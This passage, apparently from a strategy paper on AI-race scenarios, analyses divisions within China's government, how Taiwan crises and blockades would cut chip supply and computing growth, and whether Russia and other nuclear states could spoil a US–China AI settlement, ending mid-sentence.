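Allied officials can judge how long an American commitment is likely to last by the form it takes. A president's statement can change overnight, an executive order lasts until a court strikes it down or a new president revokes it, and a statute or a contract with a developer usually lasts longer. A country's essential services should not depend on presidential statements or executive orders. Allies with computing capacity in the United States should also follow politics in the states that host it, since New York's moratorium came from the state government.

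Foreign ministries could prepare for a disputed election by agreeing with one another to deal only with the sitting administration until noon on 20 January, and to postpone new AI agreements until Congress has counted the votes. Privately approaching governors or one candidate would be riskier, because it could look like foreign interference and the other candidate might win.

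## A divided China

Race scenarios depend even more on a united China than on a united America. In *AI 2027*, Beijing starts merging its laboratories into one national project in mid-2026. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of writers who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest. One of them, Aschenbrenner, expects a hard contest if the Communist Party mobilises. Amadori and colleagues add that the winner might not stay stable at home.

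No merger had taken place by mid-2026, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still train rival models. The closest thing to a national project is a draft five-year plan for a network of AI data centres, which would cost about $295 billion and use 80% Chinese technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). That averages $59 billion a year, less than half the $139 billion that the consultancy Rhodium Group expects China's largest technology companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone (Radar Digital, *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*). The state network could also serve many separate laboratories as easily as a single one.

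China counts as divided here only if Beijing cannot get provinces, companies, agencies or its own leaders to follow one AI policy. Rivalry between laboratories is not enough. In the 1980s the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described Chinese ministries and provinces bargaining over orders from the top and reshaping them, a system that scholars call "fragmented authoritarianism". Bartley finds that this thesis is increasingly being challenged, because Beijing now treats AI as a security matter and presses local governments and companies to comply.

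### Central and provincial governments

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local officials always proposed the same projects: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). A year later, the authorities in Dongguan announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island in the town of Shatian, one of several such projects described in *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026). Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers for computing time (Lian, 2026). Jiujiang, in Jiangxi, has a 2 billion yuan industry fund and subsidises both computing and electricity (Zhang and Xu, 2026).

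Xi warned against disorderly expansion again in October 2026. In November, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, criticised local governments for rushing to buy an "admission ticket" to the industry. They had bought weaker chips without finding customers, and these chips cannot meet the demands of large models, according to Jinrongjie's *学习时报：算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site.

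China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in November 2024 and almost 400 more under construction or in planning, according to *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (Sheng, Wang and Long, 2026). Governments and their investment companies make up about 35% of the investors. An institute at the server maker Inspur estimates that the centres use only about 30% of their computing power on average.

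Beijing helped cause this. Sheng and colleagues note that a central directive of December 2024 made it easier for local governments to finance computing equipment with special bonds. According to WDEZ, Xi has also urged Jiangsu, a province with more than 1,500 AI companies and 66 large models, to lead in technology-driven growth. Local officials who build more data centres can therefore claim to be following central policy.

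So far this is duplication, and it wouldn't stop Beijing from setting a national policy. It would become a real division if local governments defied an important order, for example by keeping a cluster running after Beijing had promised to limit training.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of local governments' reported capacity exists or works. *Study Times* put the occupancy of data-centre racks at 71.4% in June 2026, far above Inspur's figure of 30%. Both could be right, because a rack can be full of chips that nobody uses, but operators of half-empty centres have a reason to inflate either figure. Public declarations of loyalty are weak evidence of compliance. Lingua Sinica reports that Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong all called special meetings to implement Xi's directives on AI, but Anthony Saich, a China specialist at Harvard, says that local officials "often feign compliance" (Loo, 2026,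 *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*).

### Competition as a strength and as waste

On a favourable reading, this rivalry means that nobody in Beijing has to pick the winner. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, not a state laboratory. Local governments also steer companies more with money than with orders, and Cheng (2025) finds that they rely on financial support to align AI firms with the central government's aims. China's solar industry grew through similar competition and now supplies most of the world's panels. Sheng and colleagues cite the same industry as a warning, because overbuilding led to losses across it. Planners in Washington should probably give more weight to China's share of the panel supply than to those losses.

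AI differs from solar power because export controls limit the supply of the best chips. A province that leaves advanced chips idle wastes money, as it would on an unneeded solar factory, but it also keeps the chips from laboratories that could use them. Small centres are also a poor substitute for large ones. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, says in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that pretraining a large foundation model takes a cluster of ten thousand high-end chips. Ten idle centres with a thousand chips each can't match such a cluster, especially if the chips come from different makers. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes state efforts to pool scarce computing, including one led by the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab.

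The 30% figure overstates the waste, though, because many of the idle chips are ones the leading companies didn't want. Local purchases may even help China in the long run by giving its chipmakers customers while they improve.

Hidden failure is a more serious problem. In 2017 a district of Wuhan backed a new chipmaker, Hongxin, with plans to invest 128 billion yuan. The company pledged its ASML lithography machine to a bank as collateral, and the project collapsed without making chips commercially. Harsher discipline may make such failures harder to find. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, who teaches Chinese studies at the University of Zurich, told Loo that officials now face punishment both for mistakes and for inaction, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want. Sheng and colleagues propose suspending new projects wherever use falls below 40%. The average centre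 is below that threshold, so the rule would give its managers another reason to exaggerate use.

### The Party and private companies

The Party and the companies may want different things from AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI development that was "strongly oriented toward applications", in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two months earlier, Alibaba's chief executive had called AGI the company's primary objective. If both meant what they said, a company may want to use its chips to train a larger model while officials want them used for applications in factories and hospitals.

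Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing treats frontier research and wide adoption as mutually reinforcing rather than competing aims, and that the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 wrote AGI-linked targets into national policy. CNAS calls China's approach to AGI a "messy" mix of approaches. CNAS's description seems closer to the evidence, since the plan sets common targets but companies still choose their own models and pay for most of the computing.

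Open defiance by a Chinese company is very unlikely. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group two days before trading was to begin, and in 2026 Beijing blocked the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore. Quiet evasion is more plausible, since a company might rent chips abroad or describe a banned training run as routine work. Outsiders would struggle to spot this because much of the Party's control is informal. They can see a fine or a new regulation, but not an official's phone call or a founder's decision to ignore it.

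### Security agencies and economic ministries

The evidence for a division between agencies is thinner and older. The best documented case is China's 2023 regulation of generative AI. In April the Cyberspace Administration, which polices the internet, published a draft that would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. Seven bodies, including the planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, issued the final version in July. It required only effective measures to improve the data, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted models not offered to the Chinese public.

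The economic ministries probably won most of that argument, but outsiders did not see it because ministries do not publish their objections to one another's drafts. The agencies ended up with a single regulation, so the episode shows bargaining rather than a breakdown. The October 2026 draft of China's export controls, which adds security limits and eases licensing for open-source exports, may reflect a similar compromise.

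If coordination within the Chinese government broke down, one ministry might approve the release of a model and a security agency might then punish the company for releasing it. A security agency could also keep an AI accident secret from the ministry that had promised to report such accidents to Washington.

### Purges and the succession

China's armed forces have lost most of their top commanders. Only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remain active on the seven-member Central Military Commission, which commands the military. Zhang's previous job was enforcing discipline. The Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people when it met in October 2026, and attendance was the lowest for such a meeting in decades, according to Loo. Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026) calls the scale of the purges unprecedented since Mao.

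On 24 November, Xinhua announced that Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, was under investigation (*Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Chen had championed the city's technology industry. The next day, shares in the AI chipmaker Biren fell 24.7% in Hong Kong. According to Radar Digital, the asset manager KraneShares attributed part of chipmakers' losses to uncertainty about Chen. The warning in *Study Times* appeared the same day, and AI shares were falling across Asia, so the effect of the investigation is hard to isolate.

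Chen is the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall, and his fall surprised even close observers. "We have no idea what got him in trouble," wrote Bishop (2026) in *Another Politburo member goes down*, adding that the rumours had been about the Party secretary of Chongqing. Outsiders can't tell whether Xi is removing rivals, corrupt officials or people who brought bad news.

The purges are also poor evidence of weakness. Chen Gang, of the National University of Singapore, told Loo that the expulsions show that the Party as a whole endorses Xi's campaign. Chen Gang estimates that the purges have removed a fifth of the Central Committee's full members, and a leader who can do that is not obviously losing control of the committee.

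The succession is a clearer danger. The next Party congress meets in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74 and will probably begin a fourth term. He has no heir, according to the headline of 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). If Xi died or fell seriously ill, the vice-president would take over the presidency under the constitution, but that post is largely ceremonial. The Central Committee would have to elect a new general secretary, and the military commission would need a new chairman. Until both posts were filled, staff at a laboratory with a dangerous model might not know whose orders to follow.

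An ordinary party congress could also affect AI policy, because officials who fear a purge avoid risky decisions. Approvals might slow, and China might send negotiators who cannot agree to anything new.

### The record of failed predictions

Foreign observers have often expected the Chinese system to break down. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that the People's Republic would last five more years, perhaps ten. In 2015 David Shambaugh, a respected specialist on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the endgame of communist rule had begun. He cited purges, the departure of wealthy people and a slowing economy. The Party has stayed in power, and China has since built one of the world's two leading AI industries.

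This record is a good reason to distrust arguments that visible trouble means imminent collapse. It gives less reason to doubt that Beijing has trouble getting accurate reports and full obedience from local officials, because Xi and the Party's own newspapers say so.

In the fifty years since Mao's death, two struggles within China's leadership, in 1976 and 1989, have ended with leaders arrested or troops in the capital. That is roughly 4% a year, but the current rate is probably lower because nothing comparable has happened for 37 years. An open split in the leadership justifies a precaution that takes little effort, but no one should base a strategy on it. Poor local compliance is likely enough that negotiators should assume some of it from the start.

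### If Beijing cannot deliver what it agreed

If China were divided, a violation would mean something different. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that Beijing is cheating on a training limit, and inspectors then find an undeclared cluster. The odds in the table are invented.

| | Local reports are reliable | Local reports are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a cluster if Beijing is cheating | 60% | 60% |
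| Chance of finding one if Beijing is honest | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that Beijing is cheating, once inspectors find one | 75% | 27% |

In the first case, the agreement has probably failed. In the second, Beijing is more likely to have been misled by its own officials, and a rival government that resumed racing at once would throw away an agreement that China's leaders were trying to keep. Negotiators should therefore include a grace period for declaring missed sites, and inspectors should choose some sites from electricity data instead of relying on Beijing's list. Beijing could use the provinces as an excuse, and the best test of this is its response. If it admits inspectors within days and shuts the cluster down, it has complied with the agreement, regardless of who built the cluster.

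Deterrence has a similar weakness, because a threat to punish China for a dangerous training run can work only if Beijing knows about the run and can stop it. Unless the danger is immediate, American officials should privately tell Beijing which site is involved before acting, and allow time for an order to reach it. They should also expect bad news to reach Xi slowly, since few senior commanders are left to deliver it.

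Past crises suggest that the planned incident channel could fail even without a purge. In January 2011 the Chinese air force tested a stealth fighter hours before Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, met President Hu Jintao. Gates thought the civilian leaders seemed surprised. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the Pentagon. His successor disappeared from public view that August, after less than six months in the job.

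The channel should therefore connect posts rather than named people, with duty officers in at least two Chinese institutions, one of them military. Both governments could test it every month and again after any senior dismissal. This would require little more than staff time. Allied governments should avoid back channels to provincial leaders or company founders, because Beijing could treat the contact as espionage and punish the people most willing to talk.

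American negotiators could try to settle technical points, such as the definition of an incident, in early 2027, and leave anything that needs a bold Chinese decision until after the congress. If Chinese officials go quiet in the months before it, that may be caution rather than refusal. It would be more worrying if a Chinese laboratory kept training after Beijing had publicly ordered it to stop.

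## Taiwan crises that change the course of AI

Beijing could disrupt AI development abroad most quickly through Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips that American developers use. Many AI stories include a Taiwan crisis, but few depend on it. In *AI 2027* and in *Mushroom Cloud Computing* by Pavel and colleagues, almost nothing else would have to change if the crisis were deleted or replaced with a banking crash.

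This section covers Taiwan crises that have effects another emergency would not. A severe earthquake could also stop chip production, but it would not put the factories under a different government or force Washington to decide whether to fight China.

### What a worked-out crisis has to specify

A planner needs to know what form the crisis takes, how long it lasts, what happens to the factories and what Taiwan's government decides. The effects and decisions in the table are inferences.

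| Form | What Chinese forces do | Likely effect on chip factories | A decision for Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection regime | Stop some merchant ships and demand customs papers | They keep running, with delays to fuel and chemicals | Whether to let shipping companies comply |
| Blockade | Stop most ships | They close as electricity runs short, but stay intact | Whether factories or homes get the remaining power |
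| Missile strikes | Hit bases, ports and power stations | They lose power and may suffer damage that takes months or years to repair | Whether to negotiate under fire |
| Invasion | Land troops | Someone destroys, disables or captures them | Whether to disable them before China can take them |

The length of a stoppage matters because a chip takes months to go from bare wafer to working data centre. Customers might barely notice a two-week stoppage, since chips already in transit would keep arriving, but a year-long one would halt most of the expansion that AI companies had planned.

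China could not simply capture a chip factory and run it, because the machines need parts and service from Dutch, Japanese and American companies. An invasion would therefore be much more likely to leave everyone without the factories than to give them to China.

### Taiwan's factories and their replacements

In 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for making logic chips below ten nanometres, and South Korea had the other 31%, according to a 2024 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. The study projected that in 2032 Taiwan would still have 47% and the United States would have 28%. AI depends on Taiwan more than these shares indicate, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the leading AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

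TSMC is building plants abroad, but most are years from full production. In the table, the status of the first four Arizona factories comes mainly from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and that of the fifth from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| TSMC factory | Chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | Increasing production |
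| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm and better | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth | Advanced | Site preparation had begun by July |
| Arizona, fifth | Advanced | Construction began on 4 December, with no public production date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first | 12 nm and older | In production, but not for leading AI chips |
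| Kumamoto, Japan, second | 3 nm, under a plan announced in February 2026 | Not yet in production |

The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for chips at two nanometres and better once the company finishes all the factories it has announced. In July TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 chip factories and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Trump said that month that the expansion would give America half of the chip market. Taiwan's economy minister replied that TSMC had 16 factories and packaging plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, and that the United States could never match that number, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Both men had reasons to exaggerate,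 but given the minister's count, America is unlikely to replace Taiwan within a few years.

Packaging could keep an American factory dependent on Taiwan even after it starts production. When Nvidia and TSMC unveiled their first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona in early 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is building one of the world's largest packaging bases in Taibao, Taiwan, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

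Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also make advanced chips, but each manufacturer's process needs its own version of a design. A company would have to adapt a design meant for TSMC and test it, which can take a year or more for a complex chip.

### What a halt does to the stock of computing power

Chips already in data centres keep working when supply halts. Suppose the world's installed AI computing power is 1 unit today and would grow to 2.3 in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that the stock of Nvidia computing power doubles about every ten months. If a crisis cut the 1.3 units of new supply by 80%, only 0.26 would arrive, and the stock would reach 1.26 instead of 2.3.

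Without the crisis, the stock would have reached 1.26 in a little over three months, so a year of crisis sets growth back by almost nine months. If Arizona and other sites could replace enough of the lost production to limit the cut to 70%, the stock would reach 1.39 after that year instead.

The table extends the example to three years. It optimistically assumes that no chips wear out and that supply returns to its planned level as soon as a crisis ends.

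| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Supply falls 80% for one year, then recovers | 1.26 | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Supply falls 30% for three years | 1.9 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Supply falls 80% for three years | 1.26 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

After three years, a mild but lasting restriction has reduced computing power more than a severe one-year halt. The worst case is that the factories cannot recover, so their survival matters more than how dramatic the crisis is.

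AI would also keep improving during a halt, though considerably more slowly. Barnett's slowest estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a compute stock of 1.26 after a year could do as much as 3.8 could today, compared with 6.9 without the crisis.

### Who loses most

The United States has more computing power than China but depends more on Taiwan for growth. Segal puts their shares in May 2025 at 75% and 15%, a ratio of five to one. If both countries had expected their computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year, a crisis that cut new supply by 80% in both would leave that ratio unchanged. If China instead lost only 30% because its own factories kept running, while the United States still lost 80%, the American lead would fall to 3.3 to one after a year and 1.8 to one after three.

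The second case probably overstates China's position. Its factories make less efficient chips on imported machines, and in a war the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would try to cut off their supplies of parts and chemicals. But planners in Washington should not assume that a halt would hurt both countries equally.

Countries and companies that have not yet bought their chips could lose the most. A developer with large data centres could keep running its models and charge more for them, but a joint laboratory of middle powers that needed three million new chips could not open. American companies would have less capacity to sell abroad, and officials in Washington would face pressure to put domestic customers first. Samsung and Intel would gain customers if the fighting did not reach South Korea.

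### The CSIS wargames

The best-known public wargames on Taiwan come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Heginbotham, Cancian and Cancian (2023) wargamed a Chinese invasion 24 times. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan stayed autonomous, but the American side lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and Taiwan's economy was ruined. China also suffered heavy losses.

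CSIS (2023) ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. To write the rules, it studied Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how many troops China could land, and used weapons data to calculate how many ballistic missiles it would take to cover an airport. The results of such games depend on their designers' choices. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024), a review of wargames from 2016 to 2023, found outcomes ranging from a quick Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure, with the chances of an American and Taiwanese victory declining over the period.

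CSIS later ran 26 games about a blockade set in 2028. *Report Launch* (2025) describes 19 games in which the designers fixed how far each side would escalate and five in which the players chose, but it leaves the other two unexplained. Escalation ranged from China's coast guard and maritime militia boarding ships to China attacking American bases in Japan and the United States striking the Chinese mainland. Each game lasted up to 20 turns, each representing a week. For each turn, a model calculated which ships were available, which got through, and how much electricity Taiwan could produce from their cargo.

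If nothing got through, Taiwan ran out of coal in week nine and electricity fell to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. With larger stocks and other preparations, electricity was still at 80% of normal in week eight. In a version where Taiwan had replaced nuclear power and coal with greener sources and natural gas, electricity fell to 20% sooner, by week eight, because gas is hard to store.

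In one wargame, Chinese forces attacked ships offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys through Japanese waters. Electricity fell to 35%, but the convoys had restored it by week 20. Taiwan and the United States both lost over a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that a blockade would bring Beijing substantial losses and risks, because any blockade creates pressure to escalate.

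Chip production would probably stop within about two months of a complete blockade of Taiwan, even if no missile hit a factory. CSIS tracked electricity, cargo and casualties but not chips, though its electricity figures suggest this outcome. TSMC alone uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so it could not operate normally if the island had power only for emergency services.

### What the cost estimates and wargames omit

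In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost about 5%. In 2022, Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or a military response. The two estimates measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

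Both estimates predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's quarterly revenue has doubled from $19.6 billion in late 2023 to roughly $39.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Morningstar's figure). A new estimate would also have to include the fall in technology shares and the data centres left without chips. A delay in AI itself would be harder to value, because people who expect AI to cure diseases soon would count it as a large loss, while those who fear misaligned superintelligence might count it as a benefit.

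The invasion games also offer little evidence about a war in which AI matters. According to Naval News' *CSIS Wargame*, they largely excluded nuclear weapons and Chinese attacks on the continental United States. If both governments thought AI would decide the war, American data centres would be obvious targets for sabotage, and each government might take over its AI developers' chips for military use.

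### Whether the AI race makes an attack likelier

CNAS warns that the race towards AGI could increase the risk of military conflict in several ways, including over Taiwan. If Beijing feared that American companies were about to build a decisive AI system with Taiwanese chips, it could try to stop the supply. American export controls already prevent China from buying the best of these chips, so China would lose less than America if the supply stopped, for example because a war destroyed TSMC's factories.

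A Chinese attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American AGI project, because it would leave existing American data centres running and, at least at first, America's lead in computing power intact. Beijing would be starting a war on the basis of a forecast if it attacked years before AGI, and if it waited until AGI was months away, the important chips would already be in American data centres. Theft or sabotage would be less risky, and a Chinese government that considered itself only a few months behind might prefer to keep racing.

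China also has older and stronger motives for acting against Taiwan. Its leaders claimed the island long before anyone made AI chips there, and their decision to use force would depend mainly on Taiwanese politics, the military balance and whether they expected America to fight. CNAS itself found that China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley's, which makes a war to prevent AGI less plausible.

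The race could still raise the risk indirectly. Arizona's chip factories reduce the damage China could do by attacking Taiwan, but they also reduce America's reasons to defend it. Each government might also misread the other's preparations. If American officials stockpiled chips to protect hospitals, for example, Beijing might think they expected a war. On balance, the AI race probably makes an attack slightly more likely, but it is not the main reason to expect one. CNAS recommends an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Officials should also run an exercise on when China might intervene to stop the United States.

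### The strait at the end of 2026

Chinese military pressure on Taiwan was high in November 2026 but not exceptional. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 294 Chinese military flights around the island that month, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. Taiwan detected 49 aircraft on 2 November, the highest daily total of the year, and none on 28 November, when it held local elections.

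Chinese coast guard activity may be a better sign than air force activity of whether China is moving toward an inspection regime. Connell counts 72 Chinese coast guard incursions by the end of November, including two patrols that month in Taiwan's eastern exclusive economic zone that China presented as law enforcement. China had not yet turned patrols into inspections, and Vigil Consilium's *Taiwan Strait weekly brief* (2026) recorded no boardings or inspections in the last full week of November.

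The governing Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing considers separatist, won 10 of Taiwan's 22 city and county governments, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes the party more likely to win the national elections in 2028. Nine days before the vote, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence". The White House was still holding up a $14 billion arms package that Trump had called a "negotiating chip", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

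In its annual review in August, Taiwan's government said Beijing was increasingly unpredictable and was learning from the problems America had faced in its war with Iran (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby*, 2026).

### A long partial blockade

China could restrict shipping for years without closing the strait. At the CSIS launch, Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. Because Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, it could present inspections as ordinary policing. Swift suggested that Beijing might justify them by alleging violations of Chinese law on making or exporting chips.

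Such a law could divide Taiwan's customers. China might let food and fuel through but demand licences for AI chips going to the United States, and offer easier terms to European or Japanese buyers. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, who was on the same panel, doubts that a coalition would form easily against a blockade, because many countries could send their ships further out to sea.

In a partial blockade, Taiwan could export chips more easily than it could import fuel. If a packaged AI chip weighs one kilogram, three million weigh 3,000 tonnes, which a large cargo plane could carry in about 30 flights. Planes could not bring in enough gas to power the chip factories, so production would depend mainly on how many gas carriers China lets through.

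Taiwan can make itself harder to coerce by storing more fuel and reopening nuclear plants. On 28 November, voters approved a referendum on ending the island's non-nuclear policy, with a preliminary count about 43,000 votes above the required threshold. Vigil Consilium notes that no regulatory step on any reactor had followed. AI companies that buy Taiwanese chips have a direct interest in whether Taiwan takes these steps.

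### A negotiated change of status

Taiwan's status could also change without fighting. A future Taiwanese government might accept a political framework with Beijing, perhaps after Washington had reduced its support. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. That is close to established American policy. A statement that the United States *opposes* independence would be a larger concession and an early sign of this scenario.

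If China gained influence over Taiwan without a war, TSMC's factories would keep running at first. The immediate problem for American officials would be deciding whether to keep treating TSMC as a trusted supplier, rather than coping with a supply shock. They faced a smaller version of this choice in 2020, when the United States stopped treating Hong Kong separately from mainland China for export controls. Doing the same to Taiwan would cut its factories off from American parts and cause some of the damage of a blockade, but if officials left the rules unchanged, China might gradually gain access to the world's best chips.

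Washington could prepare by deciding what conditions TSMC would have to meet to keep its access, such as independent audits of its customers and limits on Chinese ownership. It should probably do this privately, since a published list could look like an invitation to negotiate Taiwan's status.

### A Taiwan that bargains

Taiwan's government can use its position in chipmaking as leverage, though most scenarios treat Taiwan as something that other countries defend or seize. Winter-Levy and colleagues cite Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors as a bet that paid off, and argue that chokepoints are most valuable when AI poses the greatest risks to a country's standing. In September 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its office there, then suspended the measure within days.

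Taiwan could not credibly make a similar threat against the United States, because it depends on American weapons. It could instead slow the transfer of its newest chipmaking processes to Arizona, or send engineers there only as the arms it has ordered arrive. It could also offer priority chip deliveries in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. American officials would resent any of these measures, but none would stop the supply of chips.

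If Taiwan bargains with its leverage, Washington may decide to replace it as a chip supplier faster. Using that leverage in small disputes would leave Taiwan with less in a crisis, so it would do best to ask only for a few things it cannot get any other way.

### Preparing without inviting an attack

Governments can prepare with reserves of chips, rules for sharing computing power, and plans for specialists to leave. Each affects deterrence differently.

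Warehousing AI chips is a bad way to keep a reserve because they become outdated quickly. If a government bought 100,000 chips at $40,000 each and they lost 30% of their value a year, the stockpile would lose $1.2 billion in value in the first year. The government could instead pay data-centre owners for the right to use some of their running chips in an emergency, and store only spare parts that are hard to replace. Either kind of reserve reduces what Beijing could gain from a short disruption. Reserves are unlikely to weaken deterrence much, though, because they don't last long enough to make America indifferent to Taiwan's fate.

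Rules for sharing compute take little money but a lot of negotiation. Without these rules, the companies that own the chips would decide who gets to use them, or the president would do so under emergency powers. Officials could agree in advance that defence, hospitals and power grids come first, and that large new training runs wait. They could also promise allies a fixed share, which would give Japan and others another reason to help keep Taiwan supplied. The rules would modestly strengthen deterrence, since Beijing would have less hope of turning allies against the United States. During a long partial blockade, a pause in training could also be part of an agreement with China.

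Plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers are the most delicate preparations for a crisis. The company employs more than 80,000 people, and its experienced engineers are hard to replace. Its Arizona factories could use some of them immediately, but a general evacuation would leave thousands without suitable work. A public plan might also persuade people in Taiwan that Washington expected to lose, and an evacuation that began too early could cause the panic that Beijing wanted. Regular staff exchanges between Taiwan and Arizona would be safer. They would help the American factories now, and some engineers would already be abroad if a crisis began.

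## Russia and other nuclear-armed states outside the race

A war over Taiwan would probably set the two leading AI powers against each other. In this branch, a nuclear-armed country with no prospect of building the best AI attacks or threatens the leader, or wrecks an agreement between the leaders. Russia is the main candidate, although its threats in *AI 2027* come to nothing.

### What a spoiler is

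*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, a 1997 article by the political scientist Stephen Stedman, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. In a later version, Stedman (2000) adds that spoilers exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact. By that standard AI has no spoilers yet, because the United States and China have not agreed to any limits. This section uses the word more broadly, for any actor that cannot win a contest or shape a settlement but can wreck either through violence or threats.

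Stedman sorts spoilers by their aims. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as security, and may settle if it gets that. A total spoiler wants all the power and will never settle. A greedy spoiler asks for more when it has less to lose by asking.

### Which states fit

The table gives estimates of total warheads in January 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The other two columns are inferences.

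| State | Warheads | What it might fear | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 | An American lead that cancels its deterrent, or a US–China deal that ignores it | Best, with both motive and means |
| North Korea | 50 | A disarming strike, or missile defences that its small arsenal cannot get through | Strong motive, less reach |
| Pakistan | 170 | India obtaining much better surveillance | Weak, since its quarrel is with India |
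| India | 180 | Chinese military AI, and rules that hold back its own industry | Weak, since it can bargain instead |
| Israel | 90 | A regional enemy with powerful AI | Partial: it has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but relies on Washington |
| France | 290 | Dependence on American AI | Weak, since it would sooner build a coalition |
| Britain | 225 | Losing American models, or anyone learning to track its submarines | Very weak |

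Advances in AI would endanger small arsenals first. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have to find only that one. But the United States is the country most likely to learn how to find it, and Britain does not expect an American attack. North Korea expects one, so it has the most to fear early on, but it could do much less than Russia to stop AI development.

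### Weak in AI, strong in weapons

Russia is far behind in AI. Segal found roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power outside the United States and China, and Russia has only part of that. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index for 2024 ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil. The state-controlled bank Sber and the technology company Yandex train large models, but none is near the frontier. Western export controls restrict Russia's supply of chips, and its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

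Russia is better placed as a user of AI than as a developer, because it can download Chinese open-weight models.

Russia's power to threaten comes from its nuclear weapons. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot push Russia far on matters that Russia would risk nuclear war over. Contests between nuclear powers depend more on resolve than on resources. This helps Russia defend what it values most, but it would not help much with a demand for a share of American AI, because few people would believe that Russia would start a nuclear war to get one.

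### The case for acting early

The main argument for expecting trouble from Russia has five premises:

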